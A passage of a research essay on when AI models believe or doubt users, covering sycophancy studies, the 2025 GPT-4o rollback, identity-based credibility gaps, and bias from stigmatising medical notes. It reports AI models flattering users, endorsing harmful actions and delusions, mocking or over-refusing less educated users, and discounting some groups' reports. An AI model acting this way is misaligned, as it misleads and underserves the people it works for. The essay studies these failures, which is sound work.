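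Lies can also do more damage when told to an AI assistant, much as Pozzi says of errors in a shared risk score. A story that fools one pharmacist may fail with the next, but a liar who finds wording that works on one copy of an assistant can reuse it on every other copy and share it with other people.

A false claim misleads language models more when it comes with a plausible argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on exercises after giving them a wrong suggestion. Two ways of presenting the suggestion lowered average performance by 11% and 7%. The third, which added a faulty justification that one of the models had produced earlier, lowered it by 34%. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models went along with false medical claims that users insisted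 on, at rates of up to 100%.

A system that honest users can correct is hard to protect from dishonest ones. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a design that attaches a confidence level to each belief the system stores. The system resists an unsupported challenge to a belief held at 0.9 but gives way once the user supplies corroboration. If a belief is weakly held, the system accepts the user's correction even when its own stored documents contradict that correction. The paper acknowledges that a hostile user can therefore rewrite any weakly held belief without corroboration.

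### Why assistants tend to agree

Developers usually finish training a chatbot by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores partly reflect what people like, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. This training can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

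OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure in detail. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

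Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, though none of those required for a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' response, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The user trial could not have caught the sycophancy, because it measured whether users liked the model, and users like sycophancy.

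### How often models agree, and what it does to people

The most thorough study of the effects on users is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They first found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had decided in every case that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

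The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. That percentage counts only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did so for 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so the share of all replies that endorsed harm was much lower. The models tested included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which are now old.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote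 to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been right in the original quarrel, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The results do show that a chatbot's verdict can change how people judge their own conduct after one conversation. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change this effect.

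In later benchmarks, models often give way only partly. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, challenged models with philosophical arguments, for instance that a commitment to avoiding harm is only a story constructed after the fact. The models shifted their position on 23.3% to 86.7% of 90 questions, but no model abandoned its position completely on more than 12.2%. Most of the shifts were partial, and human raters and the AI judge disagreed most about these.

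*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports similar ambiguity when users state something false. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, received false statements in five languages from a supposed student or professor asking for reading suggestions. They pushed back in 65.3% of replies, but 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with affirmation, and the affirmation tended to come first. A study with 300 people suggested that such mixed replies may not correct readers' misconceptions. Counting only whether models object would therefore understate the problem.

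The evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions is much thinner. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints that the April update had supported "outright delusions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responded to a *New York Times* article about how ChatGPT's answers had sent users "spiraling".

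These reports establish that a chatbot has endorsed dangerous and apparently delusional ideas, but not how often this happens or whether the chatbot made anyone ill. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more as a result, so heavy use before a crisis does not prove that the chatbot caused it.

### Agreement without belief

Sceptics read all this as evidence that AI systems believe people too readily. One reply is that a system can agree with someone without believing them. Suppose a landlord and her tenant separately ask the same chatbot about a deposit. He says he left the flat clean, she says he left it filthy, and the chatbot tells each of them that they are right. It cannot have believed both, and neither person's report has affected what it would tell the other.

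Bayes' rule also shows how little a user learns when the chatbot agrees with her if it endorses most stories, true or false. If it endorses 95% of true stories and 90% of false ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. A user who was 50% sure of her story beforehand should be about 51% sure afterwards.

The Reddit posts show that it is possible to believe a person's account and still disagree with them. The voters who condemned the posters knew only what the posters had written, and condemned them largely because they took it seriously. A sympathetic friend may likewise believe every word of someone's story and still tell them to apologise. If this is right, developers can reduce sycophancy without making systems more suspicious of what people report.

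But the reply overstates how indiscriminate models are. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models objected less to a false claim when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend, as a sensible hearer would. The faulty justifications in the dice tests also did more damage than the other wrong suggestions, so the models did not treat everything a user said alike. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that agreement has several causes, and it separates politeness from epistemic deference, in which a model defers to the user's supposed knowledge. The reply holds for politeness, but deference looks much more like the excess of belief that worries sceptics.

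The reply is harder to apply when the user holds a false belief that matters to them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour is poisoning his water. He has twice seen the neighbour near his outside tap at night, and the water tastes of metal. A sycophantic chatbot would agree that the neighbour is dangerous, while a dismissive one would tell him he sounds anxious and suggest a walk. A chatbot that credited him would accept that the water tastes of metal, tell him to stop drinking it and have it tested, and say that old pipes are a more likely cause than poison.

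Only the last of these replies uses what he knows, yet he may feel that only the sycophantic chatbot believes him, and he may prefer it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people can be wrong about whether a hearer has taken them seriously. That claim is reasonable, though uncomfortable for anyone who wants systems to trust what people say. If the pipes are leaching lead, the sycophantic and dismissive chatbots have both left him drinking the water.

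Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, discusses the real case of the biologist Richard Dawkins, who published an essay in May 2026 concluding that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was conscious. That belief is contested rather than plainly false. Dawkins had talked to Claude for three days, named it Claudia, and kept his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. An agreeable system can thus lead people to say less even when they don't fear being disbelieved. A good discussion would have examined the doubts that Dawkins held back.

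Ximenes also argues that models defer to famous authors because they were trained on those authors' work. The evidence is a single exchange in which Ximenes told a model that it had been defending Dawkins, and the model agreed and attributed this to its training data. A sycophantic model would have agreed whether or not Ximenes was right.

### Both faults in one model

A system can yield to pressure without evidence and still discount good evidence because it came from a user. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions with known answers. When a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as something the user thought. The table gives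 averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user claimed the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Every model used the evidence less, on average, when it came from the user than when it came from a reference note, though the user's version worked slightly better on one of the four question sets, which covers common misconceptions. A sceptic can defend some of this gap, since a reference note deserves more trust than a stranger's opinion, and "I think" signals uncertainty. But the pressure message also began with "I think" and contained no evidence, and it changed both Llama models' answers more often than the user's evidence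 did. This comparison is rough because the pressure test used questions the model had answered correctly and the evidence test used questions it had got wrong.

The study used general knowledge, fact-checking and arithmetic questions, so it does not show how models treat users' reports about their own lives. The same combination could easily arise there. The pharmacy's assistant should question the dizzy customer's opinion that she can skip tomorrow's dose and take her report of dizziness seriously, but it might tell her the plan sounds sensible and attribute the dizziness to nerves.

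Stronger models also resist correct feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models up to ten attempts at problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model with access to the solution explained the mistake without revealing the answer. All the models improved, but less than they could have by using the feedback fully. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best remained 15% to 25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

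The feedback in that study came from a model, so the failure cannot be a prejudice against human speakers. Long chains of reasoning may just be difficult to repair. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports better results. On naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the problem with its earlier response in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model improved from 26% to 53% with feedback. Models do use what users tell them, though they still fail to use some of it.

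### Whether training against sycophancy makes models dismissive

In small models, training against sycophancy often makes them dismissive. Ma and colleagues trained their models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this lowered Llama-3.1's rate of giving way by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered its use of good evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to use good evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning also resisted sycophancy, but accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of valid corrections.

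Researchers can also steer a model by altering its internal activity while it runs. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering a model away from sycophantic agreement could also reduce its agreement with true statements, by 30% when the prompt was neutral. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) entirely removed one model's tendency to abandon correct answers when it had to answer without reasoning first, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

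In a separate experiment, Lee gave the same model, Qwen3-4B, different amounts of space to reply after a user said only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a few sentences, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With room to reason at length, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The limit on length had mainly hidden the model's ability to correct itself. But the challenge contained no information, so the model was rechecking its own work rather than learning from the user.

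Evidence about commercial chatbots is indirect. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged complaints that the previous version could be "overly cautious or preachy" and said that it sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. That version habitually used phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Someone who reports a problem at work and receives that reply has reason to feel disbelieved. But OpenAI does not attribute the tone to its efforts against sycophancy, and other safety training could explain it equally well.

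### Which error costs more

Sceptics are right that sycophancy is better documented than wrongful disbelief, but researchers have looked for it far more often. Lee notes that most studies count how often a model abandons a correct answer and rarely report how often it corrects a wrong one. A benchmark that never gives a model a true report to reject cannot detect wrongful disbelief. The evidence that models err mainly towards agreement is good when people ask for advice about their own conduct, but much weaker when they report facts that a system might doubt.

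Whether a system should act on a report depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on how likely the report is to be true. If *T* is the cost of trusting a false report and *D* the cost of doubting a true one, the system should act when the probability that the report is true exceeds:

*T* / (*T* + *D*)

For the customer who feels dizzy, a false alarm takes five minutes of a pharmacist's time, while ignoring a true report may lead to a fall. If ignoring a true report is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should pass her message on even when the probability that it is true is just above 1%. The assistant needs to be much surer of the man who asks for his wife's medicines. If paramedics can get the list from the chain's emergency line within minutes, doubting him does little harm, while giving the list to a hostile former husband could harm her greatly. If the second harm is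 20 times the first, the assistant should not give him the list unless it is more than 95% sure he is telling the truth. It can still treat the emergency as real and give him the emergency line's number.

The two mistakes also often harm different people. Wrongful doubt mostly harms the speaker, especially when the system controls access to something they need, such as a doctor, a benefit or a complaints procedure. Credulity harms the speaker when it confirms a dangerous belief, but it often harms someone outside the conversation, like the wife in the example. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or consider their point of view. That person does not know the conversation took place and cannot correct what was said.

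Lee gives a rule for when a bare challenge improves a model's answers. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, *a* was 66%, and the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points. At the same *c* and *k*, it would have lowered accuracy for a model that was right more than 76% of the time. This supports the sceptic's argument on matters of general knowledge, where models keep improving and a challenge can therefore overturn more correct answers. The support is much weaker when a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant that her dizziness began an hour after the first tablet, because the assistant's first guess about that was unlikely to be right.

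## Whether AI systems treat the same report differently depending on who makes it

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives the message about dizziness a thousand times, word for word, with half the copies signed Emily Walsh and half signed Lakisha Washington. If it consistently believes one of them more, the names must be the reason. The view that AI systems wrong people by discounting their reports depends on the results of tests like this, which hold the report fixed, vary only the cues to who is making it, and measure how far the system believes it.

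If the assistant gave one woman's report more credence than the other's, that would show that identity matters, but not which of them it had misjudged. To find a credibility deficit, the tester also has to know how much credence each woman was due, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task.

The tester also has to measure how much the assistant believes each customer, not only what it advises, since it can believe two customers equally and still advise them differently. The most direct measure would be the probability the assistant assigns to the customer's statement, but few experiments record it.

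### Worse answers for some users

Some experiments measure how well a system serves different people. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The three models they tested, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all answered the misconception questions less accurately for users with little education or non-native English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. In one reply, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

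The models treated these users worse but did not disbelieve them. The users only asked questions and stated their backgrounds, which the models accepted. A system that treats a villager as unable to follow an explanation might also discount her report of a faulty machine, but that would need a separate test. Users whom a chatbot mocks may also tell it less, which would be testimonial smothering. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user biographies in their study, most of which a language model wrote, may exaggerate the effect. Developers have since replaced all three models.

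*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found similar differences when only the user's writing style hinted at their identity. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants. The medical result is closer to the fixed-report test because the patient reports symptoms, but the advice alone cannot show whether a model doubted those symptoms. Research on spoken conversation has the same limitation. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares models' replies to speakers with six accents for helpfulness, respect and how much competence they assume, but these measures don't show whether a model believed the speaker.

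### A game in which the value of a report is known

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the fixed-report test. Its experiment uses two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A model is shown one chip and has to estimate which urn it came from. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model is not told this and has to estimate how reliable the participant is. Only the description of the participant changes, for example from "a white participant" to "a Black participant".

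If *p* is the share of red chips in the red urn, and of blue chips in the blue urn, and *q* is the participant's reliability, a report of a red chip has this likelihood ratio in favour of the red urn:

[(1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)] / [*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)]

When *p* and *q* are both 0.8, the ratio is about 2.1, which raises a probability of 50% to 68%. If the model puts *q* at 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the probability. Arnold and colleagues say a model that answers exactly 0.5 has declined to assess the participant.

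The study covered ten configurations of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, some at both low and high reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before answering. The table shows five of these configurations, with 150 sessions for each race.

| Model and reasoning effort | Set aside black participants' reports | Set aside white participants' reports | Average trust in black participants, when assessed | Average trust in white participants, when assessed |
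|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Luna set aside black participants' reports five times as often as white participants', but when it did assess reports, it rated black participants as slightly more reliable. Across all sessions, its average reliability rating was 0.69 for black participants and 0.78 for white participants. Anyone auditing Luna who discarded its answers of 0.5 as neutral would have concluded that it favoured black participants.

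This is good evidence of a credibility deficit in one model. When the prompt gave no description, Luna answered 0.5 in only 13% of sessions, though that would be a reasonable answer about a stranger. It therefore treated many black participants as less credible than it usually treated strangers. Neither writing style nor reliability can explain the gap, because the words of the report were the same and every participant told the truth equally often. Arnold and colleagues also checked whether the prompt had suggested the answer by defining 0.5 as "no information". Without the definition, the model disregarded reports less often but still did so far more for black participants, at 27% against 3%.

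However, not every model showed this gap. Luna showed a smaller gap at low effort, Terra leaned in the opposite direction, and the differences for Haiku and Sonnet were not statistically significant. Before Claude Fable 5.1 could answer, a safety system refused the prompt for 66% of black participants and 41% of white ones. A game about coloured chips also differs greatly from a conversation about illness. The participant has nothing at stake, the report includes the hesitant phrase "for what it's worth", and the prompt requires a reliability score that an ordinary chatbot would never have to state.

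Arnold and colleagues blame training against discrimination, which they think teaches models not to use race and leads them to discard the person's information along with it. In English, 65% of Luna's justifications for setting aside a "Black" participant's report mentioned race. In Spanish, none did for "negro", but 70% did for "afrodescendiente", which suggests that Luna had learned to be careful with particular words. But Luna also set aside 67% of reports from an "Indigenous" participant, and only 3% of its justifications mentioned identity. Models also gave much the same written reason for scores of 0.5 and 0.9, so these explanations are weak evidence about the cause. If the diagnosis is right, an attempt to be fair produced the deficit, which is then harder to call prejudice in Fricker's sense.

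Simple instructions made things worse. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, the share of reports it set aside rose from 34% to 72% for black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside most reports from every group. Evidence worked better when they gave it over 12 rounds, scoring the model's stated reliability and revealing after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust had fallen below 0.02 in at least four of the five configurations they tested.

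Prejudice in Fricker's sense persists despite contrary evidence, and these gaps in trust apparently did not. But three of the five configurations trusted almost no one at first, so they had little or no gap to close. Opus is a clearer example of correction. Its trust was initially higher for the black participant, at 0.90 against 0.82, and became nearly equal after it saw identical records.

### Reports of pain

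Because doctors underestimate some patients' pain, researchers have tested whether language models do too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models that hospitals can run on their own computers. Young and Matthews wrote six cases and took 50 more from Q-Pain, a set written by a clinician. They presented each case with eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes, and either stated the identity in the prompt or implied it through a name.

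Across 58,080 responses, no difference between a white man and any other patient remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, average pain ratings differed by less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that stood out within individual models all favoured black patients. The treatment results are less precise. Most differences in how often models offered an opioid were probably smaller than ten percentage points, but a gap of several points would still matter to patients.

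Most of this experiment tests how models assess pain, which is not quite the same as whether they believe patients. In the main version of their own six cases, Young and Matthews described only behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb. They had removed patients' own pain ratings because four small models in a pilot copied the patient's number in 61% to 100% of responses, and a copied number cannot reveal a biased assessment. This copying is their most direct evidence about credibility. A doctor who writes down nine because the patient said nine has taken the patient's word for it, and the models did this for every group almost equally. The evidence is limited, because the pilot had only six cases and a model can repeat a number without giving it any weight in choosing a treatment.

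The study also shows how easily such tests can mislead. One model, Ministral 3, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of runs with exactly the same prompt. If researchers report only how often an answer changes when they change the patient's sex, readers can't tell how much of that is random. The choice of names can also skew the results. Another model, Gemma 3, rated the pain of patients called Greg Baker slightly lower than anyone else's, including the other white man's, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, Gemma would have seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than white men's.

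Young and Matthews cite a study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently by race and gender, and a later one in which GPT-4 and Gemini did not. They suggest that training models to follow instructions and human preferences removed the most direct form of the bias, though they did not test this. Some later models still show bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

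Other medical experiments have found large differences, but in the treatment that models recommend. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social descriptions of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other groups.

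Sending some patients to urgent care more often is hard to interpret as disbelief, but a mental health referral is more ambiguous. If a model refers a patient with chest pain for counselling, it may have attributed the pain to anxiety and so discounted her account of what is wrong, or it may have offered counselling in addition to recommending a heart test. Asking the model how likely the pain was to have a physical cause would help to distinguish these cases.

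Race and sex may also be the wrong cues to focus on. Young and Matthews cite work by Jarrett and colleagues, who used patients' outcomes to judge whether changes in the priority that models gave emergency patients were harmful. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not. Psychiatric history can be medically relevant, so a model may sometimes be right to consider it, but that defence is weaker here because the outcomes showed that these changes were harmful.

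### The way people speak and write

A label such as "a Black woman" may prompt a model to be careful in a way that a person's ordinary speech does not. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues addressed this by adapting a linguistics method in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked the models to make predictions about the writers. In one version, the texts had the same meaning in both dialects.

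Dialect affected the models' decisions about people. The version with matched meanings makes it unlikely that the topics people wrote about caused the difference. But the models judged the writers' character, suitability for jobs and criminality, not whether the texts were true. A low opinion of someone's character is an obvious reason to disbelieve them, so this is good evidence of a risk that models will disbelieve people because of their dialect, at least in models from 2024 or earlier.

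Medical researchers have also varied how patients write. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the patient's gender and the style and format of clinical cases, then asked clinicians and models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed further resources. Changes in gender and language style affected the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) builds on similar work, using shifts in tone that reflect how patients really speak and that earlier research links to under-represented groups.

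Tone is harder to interpret than a name, because it can carry information. "It hurts" and "I suppose it hurts a bit" are different reports, and a careful hearer should respond to them differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* acknowledges that some altered versions may hide or downplay clinical information. Comparing models with clinicians helps, since both read the same altered versions, but the clinicians may have missed something relevant.

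An AI system can also be biased by how it responds to tone, even if it doesn't identify the writer's group. Suppose the women who write to the pharmacy hedge more than the men, out of politeness, even when they are equally sure of their symptoms. An assistant that takes every hedge as doubt will then give women less credence on average than they are due. A test that changes only the signature will miss this bias, because the hedges stay in the message whichever name is at the bottom. The tester would need to know how accurate hedged and unhedged messages from each group turned out to be.

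### Witnesses, complaints and asylum claims

Few studies directly test whether models believe particular groups of witnesses, complainants or asylum seekers. The closest research examines more generally whom models trust. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that a described person's age, gender or religion sometimes had a large effect on how much trust models expressed in them. The effects were much weaker and less consistent among human respondents. But belief in a report depends on how plausible the report is as well as on trust in the person making it.

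A label saying who made a claim can change how a model treats it, even when nothing else changes. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models the same answers and attributed them to human experts, friends or other language models. Answers attributed to experts changed the models' judgements most, even though the answers were uninformative on average. Experts usually deserve more credence, so this is closer to a credibility excess than to prejudice. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) had 40 open models judge dialogue from Werewolf, a game in which players accuse one another of being secret killers, and describes a tendency to believe trusted speakers uncritically. Neither study is about social groups.

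The effect of a label can also depend on the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed meaningless but profound-sounding statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. The models treated the spiritual leader as credible when he used New Age language but as much less credible when he used the vocabulary of physics, while the scientist's credibility changed little. A tester who used only one subject would miss this. A model might accept a nurse's report of a patient's symptoms but discount her report of a fault in the hospital's software, and averaging the two results could hide the problem.

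In research on immigration, the bias found in a model can depend on what the tester asks. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT models choose between applicants, and for most countries nationality made no statistically significant difference. In an interview, however, GPT-4 suggested that people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks". Neither method gave the model a personal account to assess. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, comes closer with a task in which a model summarises a refugee's claim, including whatever matters for judging credibility, while the researchers vary the applicant's name. Bias could be hard to spot in these summaries because the model never has to state whether the applicant is credible and might instead omit a detail that supports the claim.

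Work on sexual violence has mostly studied human judges. *The Perfect Victim* (2023) trained a model to find statements about victims' credibility in Israeli court judgments. Most of these statements found the victim credible, but both favourable and unfavourable ones echoed myths about rape. Researchers can use such a model to study what judges wrote. To test the model's own judgement, they would need to give it the same complaint, attributed to different people, and ask how likely it was to be true.

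### Doubt written into medical records

Many patients never speak to the AI system that assesses them. It reads a clinician's notes instead. One clinician might write that a man "still has 10/10 pain", while another writes that he "is insisting" that his pain is "still a 10". Both notes report the same complaint, but the second suggests that he may be exaggerating.

Estimates of how common such wording is vary widely. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found it in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on their type. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* looked specifically for doubt about what patients had reported,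 and found it in most of 54,936 admission notes.

Much of the disagreement is probably due to researchers counting different words. Doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly two centuries, often without meaning to express doubt. The software that searches for such words may also make mistakes. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of this research, found only one study that had checked its accuracy. The racial difference is more consistent than the totals. Himmelstein and colleagues found more stigmatising language about black patients, and the study of doubt found the same after statistical adjustment. Neither result shows how often the doubt was warranted, because the notes do not show how accurate the patients were.

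In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to these notes. They wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain but has no objective test. They added wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, without changing vital signs or laboratory results. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among treatments.

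A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and adding more such sentences increased the effect. Sentences expressing doubt affected treatment more than those expressing blame or disparagement. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, where the models had the least objective evidence. The wording mattered far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

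These results show that models respond to the clinician's attitude, but less intensive treatment does not prove that they disbelieved the patient. The models also completed a questionnaire about their attitude to the patient. One item, on how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort, is close to a measure of belief. But Huang and colleagues mainly report the total score, which combines this item with others about liking, respect and drug abuse. The total fell for every model and condition. Reporting the exaggeration item separately would be more informative.

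A model may also have a reason to take the wording seriously, because the clinician, unlike the model, has met the patient. Some invented figures show when this becomes unfair. Suppose 10% of patients exaggerate, and clinicians use the word "insists" for 40% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. The word then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of exaggeration to 18%. Now suppose clinicians, out of prejudice, use the word more often for black patients, for 60% of those who exaggerate and 40% of those who don't. The ratio for black patients is then only 1.5, and the probability should be 14%.

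A model that uses 18% for everyone overestimates the chance that a black patient whose notes contain the word is being dishonest. The error for each patient is small, but twice as many honest black patients have the word in their notes, so many more of them come under suspicion. The prejudice reaches the model through the notes, and the model treats identical notes identically, so a test that changed only the patient's race would not detect it.

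Software may then pass the doubt on. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians already copy old wording into new records. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that notes written by AI may repeat the stigma in their training text, but does not measure this. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the notes in neutral language before choosing a treatment. This worked less well than having the models reason at greater length, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. They conclude that models have trouble recognising the wording that influences them.

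Summaries can also weaken a report by leaving parts of it out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from a London council and made male and female versions of each. Llama 3 summarised both versions alike. Summaries by Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health and more often downplayed women's needs. Both models date from 2024, but the experiment used real records and changed only gender, so differences in people's needs cannot explain the result. Such omissions can harm women even when nobody disbelieves them. If a woman tells her carer that she can no longer manage the stairs and the summary leaves this out, a social worker who reads only the summary won't know she said it.

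## Whether a system may overrule what people say about their own minds

A woman's smartwatch registers a fast pulse and labels her stressed, but she says she feels calm. Most people would believe her about her mood, though they would trust the watch over her on how far she had walked that day. Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the presumption that people's sincere statements about their own present mental states are correct. Software now infers such states from people's phones, faces and typed words, so its output can contradict what they say on a subject where others usually defer to them.

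### Where the authority comes from

One explanation for people's authority about their own minds is privileged access. People know their own feelings directly, while everyone else has to infer them from words and behaviour. A patient can say at once whether a pain is sharp or dull, but her doctor has to ask. On this view, she is like the only witness to an event, and her authority lasts only until someone else has better information.

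Another explanation is that such statements, which philosophers call avowals, express a state rather than describe it. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that a hurt child first cries, and that adults then teach him to say "it hurts" instead. Dorit Bar-On argues in *Speaking My Mind* (2004) that an avowal can express a feeling and still be true or false. Someone who hears a man groan can accuse him of faking, but cannot sensibly tell him that he has misread the evidence, because he was not going by evidence.

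The two explanations disagree about whether better sensors could justify trusting a system over the speaker. If the speaker's authority depends on information, they could, just as a thermometer is more reliable than a parent's hand on a forehead. If it depends on expression, more data would not settle the matter in the same way, because the woman who says she is calm is expressing her state of mind rather than measuring it. But she could still be lying or using the wrong word, so both explanations support only a presumption that the speaker is right, which evidence can defeat.

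### Feelings, causes, traits and predictions

The pharmacy's customer might tell the night-time assistant that she feels dizzy, that her new tablets are causing it, that she is not an anxious person, and that she will be fine by morning. All four statements are about her, but she has less authority on each one than on the one before it.

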